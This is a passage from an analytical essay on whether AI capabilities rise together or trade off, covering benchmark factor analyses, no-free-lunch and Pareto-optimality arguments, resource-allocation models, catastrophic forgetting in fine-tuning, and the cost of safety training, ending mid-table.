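### Taking out the passage of time

Benchmark scores could correlate because newer models are better at nearly everything, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI notes that METR's results on time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and that models released so far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

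Krakauer removed this trend by predicting each model's score from its release date and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that do unusually well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others.

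Zhu made a similar adjustment, after which his first factor explained 59.6 per cent of the shared variance, down from 74.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the fall is wide, from −5 to 33 percentage points. Zhu points out that the trend over time includes real progress, so removing it gives a conservative estimate of how much the models have in common.

Model size has a comparable effect. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters in models on a public leaderboard, the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He also reports that one factor explained 72 per cent of the shared variance in a standard analysis, while his own statistical model, which includes size, produced two large factors that explained 41 and 36 per cent. However, he got nearly the same split when he left size out and only converted the scores with an S-shaped curve like the one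 behind the ECI, so the split seems to come from the conversion rather than from including size. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92 per cent. The apparent strength of the general factor can therefore depend on the choice of scale, as the apparent speed of progress does.

Krakauer also claims that the general factor is now declining. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. He attributes the decline to developers specialising, for example in models that reason at length before they answer. But the 64 per cent figure is based on four models. Krakauer acknowledges that these are too few for a permutation test, so he cannot confirm a second factor.

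The earlier part of the decline is also weak evidence. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each period. Krakauer calculates that unrelated scores from seven models would produce a share of at least 58 per cent about one time in twenty, so a sample this small can produce a large share by chance. The share would also fall if the models became more alike. Suppose each pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.9, and the spread of the models' general ability then halves while everything else stays the same. The correlation falls to 0.69 and the share falls from 92 to 75 per cent, even though the models have not specialised. Krakauer's models had less room to differ in the later period because their average score had risen from 59 to 80 per cent.

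### What negative residuals can show

After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were now negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that once the general factor is removed, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another". If he is right, trade-offs are already visible in ordinary benchmark scores.

The negative average has a simpler explanation. The calculation that follows is new here and does not come from Krakauer. Let z_j be a model's rescaled score on benchmark j, and let K be the number of benchmarks. If the first component weights them all equally, removing it amounts to subtracting the model's own average:

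e_j = z_j − (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_K) / K

The residuals e_1 to e_K of any model must add up to zero, because some scores can be above the model's average only if others are below it. A sum that is always zero has a variance of zero. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances of all the pairs, so if each residual has variance s² and the average correlation between residuals is r̄:

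0 = K s² + K(K − 1) s² r̄

Solving for r̄ gives −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer's benchmarks have almost equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46, and his average of −0.24 is almost exactly the value this formula gives. Any five benchmarks with equal weights and similar residual variances would give about the same average, whether or not the abilities trade off against each other.

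The individual pairs are more informative, since the arithmetic fixes only their average. The residual correlation was +0.59 between GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. It was +0.53 between GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Correlations between the two groups were strongly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA. Among models of the same overall standard, those that are relatively good at GPQA therefore tend to be relatively bad at GSM8K. They need not be worse in absolute terms, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is +0.47 when only the time trend is removed.

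The groups, which Krakauer interprets as reasoning and execution, may differ only in how hard their tests are. Suppose five models differ in a single ability and take two easy tests, each with a difficulty of −1, and two hard ones, each with a difficulty of 1. Their scores follow the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. The last two columns show how many percentage points each score lies above or below what the first component predicts.

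| Ability | Score on each easy test | Score on each hard test | Easy residual | Hard residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 5% | −5.6 | +5.6 |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | +6.4 | −6.4 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | −5.6 | +5.6 |

The residuals of the two easy tests have a correlation of 1, as do those of the two hard tests, and the correlation between the groups is −1. The models have only one ability, and the better ones do better on every test, but these correlations look like a perfect trade-off between two kinds of ability. The pattern arises because models of middling ability get most of the points on the easy tests but few on the hard ones.

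Krakauer found about the same correlation between GSM8K and GPQA in two successive periods (−0.74 and −0.77), and he takes this as a sign of something real in how the models work. But a difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks would also persist from one period to the next. His residuals are compatible with specialisation but don't establish it. Comparisons between different models also can't show what happens to a single model when its developers improve one ability with fixed resources.

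### Uneven profiles

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. The factor describes how models differ from each other, and they can all share the same weaknesses. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 per cent on a science exam and 20, 30 and 40 per cent on visual puzzles, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even though every model scores 50 points lower on the puzzles.

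AI researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, which doesn't change how many there are. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. The essay argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI.

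Taken broadly, that contrast conflicts with the benchmark studies, in which a model's score on one test predicts its scores on others quite well. It is more convincing for single problems. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it can hide failures on slight variations of them. It can also be too high if the questions were in the model's training data. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

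Haznitrama and colleagues compared how uneven abilities are in models and in people. They adapted three psychological tests of basic mental functions and gave them to ten models from 2025 and to small groups of people. One test, Raven's matrices, involves completing a pattern. People got 81 per cent right when the patterns were pictures but only about 44 per cent when they were strings of symbols, whereas models tended to do better with text. In another test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen any needlessly. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so memory was their main difficulty. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even with the full record.

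Two people typically agreed closely about which versions of the tests were harder, with a median correlation of 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as another person would. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative, so some did relatively better on the versions that people found harder.

### One axis or four?

Unevenness of this kind makes it hard to place people and models on the same scale. On ARC-AGI, the first version of Chollet's visual puzzles, graduates in science and engineering score 98 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, highly educated people from other fields score about 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Many language models show the opposite pattern. A single axis cannot represent both results, because if ability were one number and higher ability meant a higher score on every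 test, whoever scored higher on ARC-AGI would also score higher on GPQA.

In September 2026, researchers dealt with this by extending the ECI from one axis to four and adding several groups of people to the test-takers. Each person or model has four abilities, and each benchmark gives every ability its own positive weight. The expected score is determined by comparing the weighted sum with the benchmark's difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

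| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because recent models have no scores |

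The estimates use data up to the end of August 2026, before ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its newest puzzles. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then required the estimates to rate experts at least as highly as generalists on everything, and favoured estimates in which each new model in a series was better than the last.

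With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, but four placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average person in fluid intelligence. A version with three axes was also unstable. However, the four-axis version predicted scores left out of the analysis far better than a single axis did, with an advantage about 30 times its standard error. The evidence that describing people and models takes more than one axis is therefore much stronger than the evidence for these particular four, or for people's exact positions on them.

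### Why do the scores rise together?

The common factor among language models has at least four possible explanations, which can all be partly true. One is that models have generally improved over time. The adjustments by Krakauer and Zhu suggest that this improvement accounts for part of the factor but not most of it. After the adjustments, models of the same age still differ greatly, probably including in size and in how much developers spent on training.

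Shared training data is another possible cause, since most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This could explain why models have similar strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't by itself explain why some models are better than others at almost everything, since that requires differences in how much they learned. The data may still matter indirectly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) links mathematical skill mostly to the amount of training data, common-sense reasoning more to the size of the model, and the ability to follow instructions only weakly to either. If developers increase data and size at the same time, mathematics and common sense will rise together even though they depend mostly on different things.

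The choice of benchmarks also contributes. Developers train models with the well-known benchmarks in mind, and Epoch AI suspects that a benchmark gets more attention if the best models do badly on it. Few tests are easy for people but hard for models. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the average score on standard benchmarks. A collection with many more such tests would probably have a weaker general factor.

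The remaining explanation is a common ability. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, from a "contingent" world, where developers must work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, while early language models trained only to predict text beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

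A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, and the adapted psychological tests come fairly close. Models' combined scores on them had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that general improvement extends to at least some unfamiliar tasks. But this result comes from only ten models, and the low correlation for Raven's pictures shows that the improvement doesn't extend equally to all unfamiliar tasks.

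The common factor is good evidence that language models can be put in a rough order, but much weaker evidence that gains in one ability carry over to others, which is the premise behind a fast climb to superintelligence. In a deep world, a system that became better at AI research would also become better at strategy and persuasion without being trained for them. Epoch AI points out that in a contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and progress stays broad only as long as they can afford to work on everything at once.

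## Must a gain in one ability cost another?

If developers have to pay for each ability separately, they can't spend the same money on two of them. Some critics of superintelligence go further and think that improving one ability inherently weakens others, so no budget could produce a mind that outdoes people at everything.

Kelly bases this claim on an engineering maxim, "You cannot optimize every dimension." In The Technium, he compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well. He expects specialised agents to beat a "do everything" mind at their own tasks. He cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. After 200 years, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

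The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives the argument a biological form in The Intrinsic Perspective, in an essay first published in 2017. He imagines a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the best-adapted species there. It would have to stand more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a hardy microscopic animal) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Anyone can define such a creature, but Hoel thinks it could not exist, because a mutation that helps in one environment often, perhaps always, does harm in others. He thinks the same is true of minds, and that no single brain or neural network could play perfect Go, instantly spot two matching pixels on a television screen, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

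Hoel's evidence from AI was that networks trained on one task did badly on others, and that no game-playing program in a study by Julian Togelius did well across a whole set of computer games. He has since conceded that individual agents now do very well at multiple tasks. He expects AI with human-level generality in his lifetime but still considers true superintelligence impossible.

Kelly and Hoel both compare the general mind with the best specialist at each task, which is a much higher standard than beating people. A decathlete loses to specialist runners, jumpers and throwers, but beats almost everyone else at all ten events. Even Good's strict definition uses the cleverest human as the standard, and that person is not the best possible specialist at everything. A commenter on Hoel's essay replied that trade-offs haven't stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety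 of problems, and that even if minds do face a Pareto frontier, humans could be far from it.

Whether anyone can move that frontier depends on what causes the trade-off. Some trade-offs are logical, so no system could do both things. Others come from limited resources, and more resources ease them. The rest come from a particular design, and a different design may avoid them. *Beyond Comorbidity*, a 2026 review of evolution and mental health, gives biological examples of the last two. A plant with limited resources has to choose between many small seeds and fewer large ones, but a plant with more resources can produce more and larger seeds. Harder, more mineralised bone withstands more compression but breaks more easily. Steel is both stronger and tougher than bone, but heavier.

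### The no-free-lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet also cites, is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider programs that look for the best of a finite number of options, such as the shortest of many delivery routes. A problem f gives each option one of a finite number of values. The program checks one option at a time and uses the values it has seen so far to choose the next. For any two such programs, a₁ and a₂:

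Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here d is any list of values that a program might find after checking m different options, P is the probability of finding exactly that list, and each sum runs over every possible problem f. On average across all problems, the two programs therefore do equally well by any measure that depends only on the values found, and neither does better than picking options at random.

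The theorem assumes that every possible problem counts equally, that a program knows nothing about a problem beyond the values it has checked, and that computing time doesn't count. Wolpert and Macready also ignore repeated checks of the same option.

A small case shows why the averages are equal. Suppose three boxes, A, B and C, may each hold a prize, and a player may open two. The fixed strategy is to open A and then B. The adaptive strategy is to open A, then B if A held a prize and C if it did not.

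| Boxes with prizes | Prizes found by fixed strategy | Prizes found by adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The adaptive strategy gains a prize when only C holds one and loses a prize when only B does. On average it gains nothing, because when all eight arrangements are equally likely, the contents of A give no information about B or C. In general, if every problem counts equally, a program can't use the data it has seen to predict the rest.

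Now suppose that in the actual world either A and B both hold prizes or neither does. Only four of the eight arrangements can occur: no prizes, C alone, A and B, or all three. The fixed strategy finds 0, 0, 2 and 2 prizes in them, and the adaptive strategy finds 0, 1, 2 and 2. The adaptive strategy now dominates the fixed one. It would still do worse if only B held a prize, but that never happens.

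The theorem guarantees that an advantage on some problems comes with a disadvantage on others, but those others can be problems that nobody will ever face. Most of the problems in the theorem's average are of this kind. With a hundred boxes there are 2^100 arrangements, and nearly all of them are as patternless as a hundred coin tosses. Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos* reports a result from a later paper by Wolpert that if all problems count equally, choosing the candidate program with the *worst* record on new data works as well as choosing the one with the best.

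Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody faces all problems equally often, but they warn that some uneven weightings also make all programs equal, for example if any rearrangement of the same values is as likely as any other. And a pattern in the world helps only a program that fits it. In the four-arrangement world, a player who reversed the adaptive strategy, opening C after finding a prize and B after finding none, would average 0.75 prizes, compared with 1 for the fixed strategy and 1.25 for the adaptive one. Wolpert and Macready's example of a good fit is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced programs that suit the kinds of map people care about.

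Hoel knows that the theorem covers every possible problem, regardless of how likely each one is. He therefore appeals to a broader "No Free Lunch principle", and suggests that it applies more strongly in more varied and changeable environments. But this principle needs separate evidence, because the theorem doesn't supply any. Variety also doesn't make the real world resemble the theorem's average over all possible problems. For example, arithmetic works the same way in accounting, navigation and chemistry, so getting better at it can help someone improve in all three.

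### A frontier that includes everyone

A second theorem seems to support Kelly even more directly. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including "do nothing", is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* he called this property a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal.

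The proof constructs an environment in which the supposedly dominated policy scores higher. Suppose a clever policy is said to dominate "do nothing". If the two policies ever behave differently, there is some history of observations after which they first choose different actions. A simple program can reproduce that history, then give the highest reward forever to an agent that does nothing at that moment, and no reward ever again to an agent that acts. The clever policy scores less than "do nothing" in this environment and so does not dominate it. The same construction shows that no policy dominates another that behaves differently. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to policies that choose at random. Restricting the comparison to simple environments doesn't avoid the result, because the environments used in the proof are themselves very simple.

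If Einstein, a squirrel and a stone are all on the frontier, then being on it doesn't show that improvement would require giving up anything worth having. The stone is on the frontier only because some possible worlds reward staying still at a particular moment. One policy can dominate another on the tasks that actually occur but not across all computable environments, just as the adaptive strategy won over four arrangements but not over eight.

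However, the proof suggests when logic could force a trade-off in practice. The environments that favour each of two rival policies look identical until the moment of choice, then reward different actions. A doctor faces the same problem if two diseases have the same symptoms but need opposite treatments. Any rule for treating those symptoms that is better for one group of patients will be worse for the other. A blood test that distinguishes the diseases removes the trade-off. Mathematics and negotiation seldom look alike, so one system can treat them differently.

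### Dividing a budget

Mathematics and negotiation can still compete for training time, memory or money. In 1986, the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong published a simple model of this kind of competition, in which an animal acquires some amount of a resource, such as food, and divides it between two traits. Biologists call this the Y-model because one supply splits into two branches.

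Suppose three AI systems have budgets of 10, 20 and 40, and each unit of budget buys one point in one of two skills:

| Budget | First skill | Second skill | Share spent on first skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |

The trade-off within each system is strict, because gaining a point in one skill always means losing a point in the other. But across the three systems, the two skills have a correlation of 0.99. Similarly, households with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars, although each household pays for both out of one income.

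*Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities* gives the formula behind this. If a budget Y is the sum of two traits, X₁ and X₂, then:

cov(X₁, X₂) = ½ [var(Y) − var(X₁) − var(X₂)]

The left side is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. In the example, the budgets have a variance of 155.6 and the skills have variances of 16.9 and 70.2, so the covariance is 34.2. If all three systems instead had a budget of 20, divided as (12, 8), (10, 10) and (8, 12), the variance of the budget would be zero and the correlation would be −1. A trade-off therefore shows up as a negative correlation only when allocation varies more than acquisition, which is the condition given in *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*.

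The strong correlations among benchmarks therefore don't refute Kelly. Developers' budgets may differ so much that the richest lead at everything, even if spending more on one ability leaves each developer less to spend on others. To detect that tradeoff, researchers have to hold a developer's budget fixed and change how the developer uses it.

But one system can still dominate another when every system faces a trade-off. The system with a budget of 40 beats both of the others at both skills, even though it puts the smallest share of its budget into the first. At the first skill, it would also beat a specialist that put a budget of 10 entirely into that skill, by 16 to 10, but it would lose to a specialist with a budget of 20, by 20 to 16. Kelly's rule that specialists beat generalists therefore holds in this model only if their budgets are close enough. A generalist can match ten specialists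 with budgets of 10 each if it has a budget of 100, which may take a lot of resources but isn't impossible.

The model also leaves out anything that helps both skills at once. Suppose a system with a budget of 20 units can put 8 into something both skills use, such as reading comprehension, and each of these units adds a point to both. If it divides the other 12 equally, it reaches (14, 14). It does better at both skills than the system that reached (10, 10) with the same budget, though it still has to choose how to divide those 12 units. How much the abilities have in common therefore matters as much as how strongly they compete for the budget.

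### Why people are not already smarter

Brains have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, so if a better memory or sharper attention had no drawbacks, natural selection should have produced it already. Small genetic changes can improve memory. In 1999, geneticists did this in mice by raising the level of one component of a receptor in their brains. Such changes haven't spread through wild populations, which suggests that they do have drawbacks.

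The human pelvis is a standard example of a trade-off. A wider birth canal would make births safer and leave room for babies with bigger brains, but the usual explanation for its narrowness is that a wider pelvis would make walking on two legs less efficient. Attention has a different kind of limit. The best level of persistence is somewhere in the middle, because people who give up on every task too early achieve little, while those who never give up waste time they could use for other tasks. This may be why stimulants often help people who start with low scores but do little for people who already do well, and sometimes worsen their performance.

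An exceptional memory may also make some other abilities worse. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. A single case is weak evidence for a general rule, but this one fits the idea that forgetting details helps people see what different experiences have in common.

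These examples suggest that human abilities are close to a compromise, but one that evolution produced for human bodies in past environments. In 2009, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed that anyone who wants to enhance a human ability should first explain why evolution has not already done so. They describe three kinds of good answer: conditions may have changed, people may want something other than the most surviving offspring, or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement.

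Changed conditions are the most relevant here, and they have loosened two limits on the human brain. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce but is a light one for people with plenty to eat. Surgeons can now deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a similar distinction about human ability as a whole. People look highly intelligent beside other animals, but that comparison doesn't show where they stand on a scale from zero to what is physically possible.

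### Which limits would a machine share?

Machines avoid some of the limits on human brains, which have to fit through a birth canal and be carried on two legs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw more than a million times as much, although it divides this among many tasks and users. Engineers can also switch a system off to replace a part, whereas living things have to survive every stage of their evolution. But earlier designs still constrain machines to some extent. Training improves a network through many small adjustments, and companies tend to build on designs that already work, so both can miss a better design that is very different from the current one.

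Other limits don't depend on having a body. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, argue that some trade-offs apply to every system with a function, whether evolution or an engineer produced it. They describe four properties that any such system needs:

- performance, the ability to produce the intended result
- efficiency, the ability to do so with few resources, including time
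- robustness, the ability to withstand damage and disturbance
- flexibility, the ability to cope with a wide range of inputs

Improving any of these abilities can weaken any of the others. The best-known trade-off is between speed and accuracy. In many models of decision-making, a person or machine collects noisy evidence one piece at a time, and waiting for more evidence makes the decision slower but more reliable. If the pieces are independent, quadrupling their number halves the typical error. Another trade-off is between exploiting the best option known so far and exploring for a better one, which takes time and may find nothing better. More flexible learning methods also tend to require more computation, and a system that copes with more kinds of input may break down faster under disturbance.

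A machine would face all of these trade-offs, but they support Kelly less than they seem to. Del Giudice and Crespi compare properties that every ability has, such as speed and reliability, rather than one ability with another. Nothing in their four definitions implies that better mathematics must mean worse negotiation. A general system might need more electricity because of its breadth and still have no weak subject. Three of the six possible pairs include efficiency, and more resources ease those trade-offs. A computer that collects evidence eight times as fast as a person can gather four times as much in half the time, making it both faster and more accurate. It still has to trade speed against accuracy, but it may be more accurate than the person at any given speed.

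Of the remaining limits, those that come from a system's design are the hardest to judge. A network that stores many skills in the same parameters may get worse at an old skill when it learns a new one. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on the network and its training, so no one can settle the question with general arguments about engineering.

### A team of specialists

A developer could try to avoid such interference by keeping the skills apart in many specialists, with a router that sends each task to one of them. If the router never made a mistake, the system would do every task as well as its best specialist for that task. Kelly's observation that machines as a class already outdo people physically would then count against him, because a router lets a customer use a class of machines as one machine.

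In practice, routers make mistakes. Suppose each specialist scores 90 on its own tasks and 30 on everyone else's, and a single general model scores 80 on all of them. If the router picks the right specialist with probability p, the team's average score is:

90p + 30(1 − p)

The team beats the general model only if the router is right more than 5/6 of the time, or about 83 per cent. If the router is right 95 per cent of the time, the team scores 87. A good router also has to recognise what each task requires, so even a team of specialists needs some general ability.

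Many tasks need more than one kind of expertise. Negotiating the price of a bridge requires engineering, law and an understanding of the other side, and each affects the others. Ten specialists can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody can train a separate expert for every combination. The specialists could instead pass the work between them, but Del Giudice and Crespi point out that delays add up when one subsystem has to wait for another, and that subsystems compete for shared resources such as memory. They also note that separate modules can each become better at their own job, and that a network with few connections between its modules takes fewer resources to build and run. In simulations they cite, pressure to reduce connections was enough by itself to make networks evolve into modules.

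Separate specialists also can't share what their skills have in common. In the earlier example, a single system reached 14 points in both skills with a budget of 20, because 8 units counted twice. Two separate specialists would need 14 units each, or 28 in total. The more the skills overlap, the more a team has to learn more than once. But a team is easier to extend, since adding a chemistry specialist leaves the others unchanged as long as the router can handle the addition. The comment on Hoel's essay suggests that software could instead reshape itself for each task and change back afterwards, so it wouldn't have to run everything at once.

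Kelly's own account of the human mind weakens a reply he could make, that a router and its specialists are not "one entity". In The Technium he borrows the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's description of human minds as "societies of minds", made up of many kinds of thinking, including deduction, spatial logic and short-term memory. If such a collection counts as one mind in a person, it should also count as one in a machine built the same way.

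## Which trade-offs have been found in trained AI systems?

When developers train a model to do one thing better, they can check whether it gets worse at anything else. If it does, the cause may be the way they trained it or a limit that any method would run into. Repeating the training with a better method, more data or more computing power helps to tell which. If the decline disappears, it was avoidable, but if it persists, the model may have reached a Pareto frontier or nobody may have found the right method yet.

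### New skills that overwrite old ones

Language models first learn from a huge and varied collection of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, can damage skills the models already had. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks since 1989.

Training on a new task can damage an old skill because many skills depend on the same weights. In an invented example, a model with two inputs and two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 1, so it answers 2 when both inputs are 1, which is correct for its old task. Its new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ is multiplied by 0. The model then answers 4 on the old task instead of 2. Training on both tasks would have found weights of 3 and −1, which get both right.

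A third task could be to answer 1 when the inputs are 0 and 1. This needs w₂ to be 1, but the other two tasks need w₁ to be 3 and the two weights to add up to 2. No pair of weights can do all three tasks, so only a model with more capacity can. Adding a third weight of −2 that counts only when both inputs are 1 would be enough.

Experiments on language models have found both kinds of loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a model with two million parameters to add numbers, reverse their digits, sort their digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. The model lost its earlier skills each time it learned a new task. It kept all four when the training data included examples of the earlier tasks, a technique called replay. The team had the model generate these examples before each new task instead of storing them.

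Replay can also prevent most forgetting in larger models. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters learned a series of tasks, and without replay its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. The fall was 2.29 points with a replay budget of 1 per cent, and 0.65 points with a budget of 10 per cent.

Marek and colleagues also found a loss that replay could not prevent. They trained a model with six million parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. The model had so little spare capacity that it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on just 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. Some developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make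 them cheap to run, so commercial models may reach this limit too. This result is the best evidence in this research of a real frontier between abilities, but it shows one only for a model of a given size.

This may explain why studies disagree about whether bigger models forget less. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that they mostly do, while *CapTrack* (2026) reports no consistent relationship for most abilities. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found very little forgetting in models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, but more once they were trained on more data, and describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent". Spare capacity depends on how much a model has already learned as well as on its size.

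### Imitation and reinforcement

There are two main ways to fine-tune a model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers, which usually come from people or another model. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5, a three-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, models that reached a similar level of new skill lost a good deal of their old skills, especially when they learned mathematics. The researchers found the same difference in a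 robot-control model that they trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p_new(y) log₂ [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

Here p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and the sum is over all answers. Suppose a model is asked to name any even digit, and initially gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10 per cent. Training could make it right every time by raising each even digit to 20 per cent, which gives a divergence of 1 bit. Training it to always answer "0" would work too, but the divergence would be 3.3 bits. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves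 the model towards whatever answers are in its training examples.

On a small network with a task like this one, the divergence explained 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Swapping the old and new probabilities in the formula raised this to 96 per cent, and the swapped version explained 71 per cent in the language models. The researchers then fine-tuned the small network on the set of correct answers closest to its original behaviour. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so training by imitation did not in itself cause the extra forgetting.

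Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models of up to eight billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning did much less damage when the model generated a fresh set of example answers before each pass through the data. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught the new task more slowly, though it preserved more of a model's internal circuits.

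Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged much of this comparison in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026). They argue that supervised fine-tuning looks bad because researchers choose the settings that give the best score on the new task. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In one experiment with tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples lowered the score on the new skill by 1.03 points but kept the score on old skills 9.27 points higher. In the case where Chen and colleagues had found the worst forgetting, supervised fine-tuning with new settings matched reinforcement learning, with almost no forgetting.

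Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate too, and found that the model fell short on the new task even with more training. But they compared only two rates in that test, whereas Joshi and colleagues searched 21 combinations of settings for each task. The wider search is more convincing about what supervised fine-tuning can do. It doesn't show that the trade-off always disappears, because a cost remained when the model learned to answer questions from the American bar exam:

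| Largest permitted loss on old skills | Gain from supervised fine-tuning | Gain from self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.3 points | 8.6 points |
| 3 points | 7.3 points | 18.5 points |
| No limit | 23.3 points | 26.8 points |

In self-distillation, the model trains on its own answers, with a copy that has seen the correct answer acting as teacher. When a loss of 3 points was allowed, self-distillation gained more than twice as much as imitation. The better method therefore reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it. Joshi and colleagues found the same general pattern in a model twice the size.

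Two of their other results suggest that legal knowledge did not displace a particular skill. When they trained models on chemistry with different settings, most of the old abilities fell or held up together. Across their experiments, performance fell mostly on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The model may have kept much of its knowledge but lost some of its ability to turn it into a usable answer.

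### The cost of safety training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affects reasoning models. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. The answers in one set, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They tested reasoning on science and mathematics benchmarks, and measured safety by how often the model gave harmful answers to 1,000 test questions.

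| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
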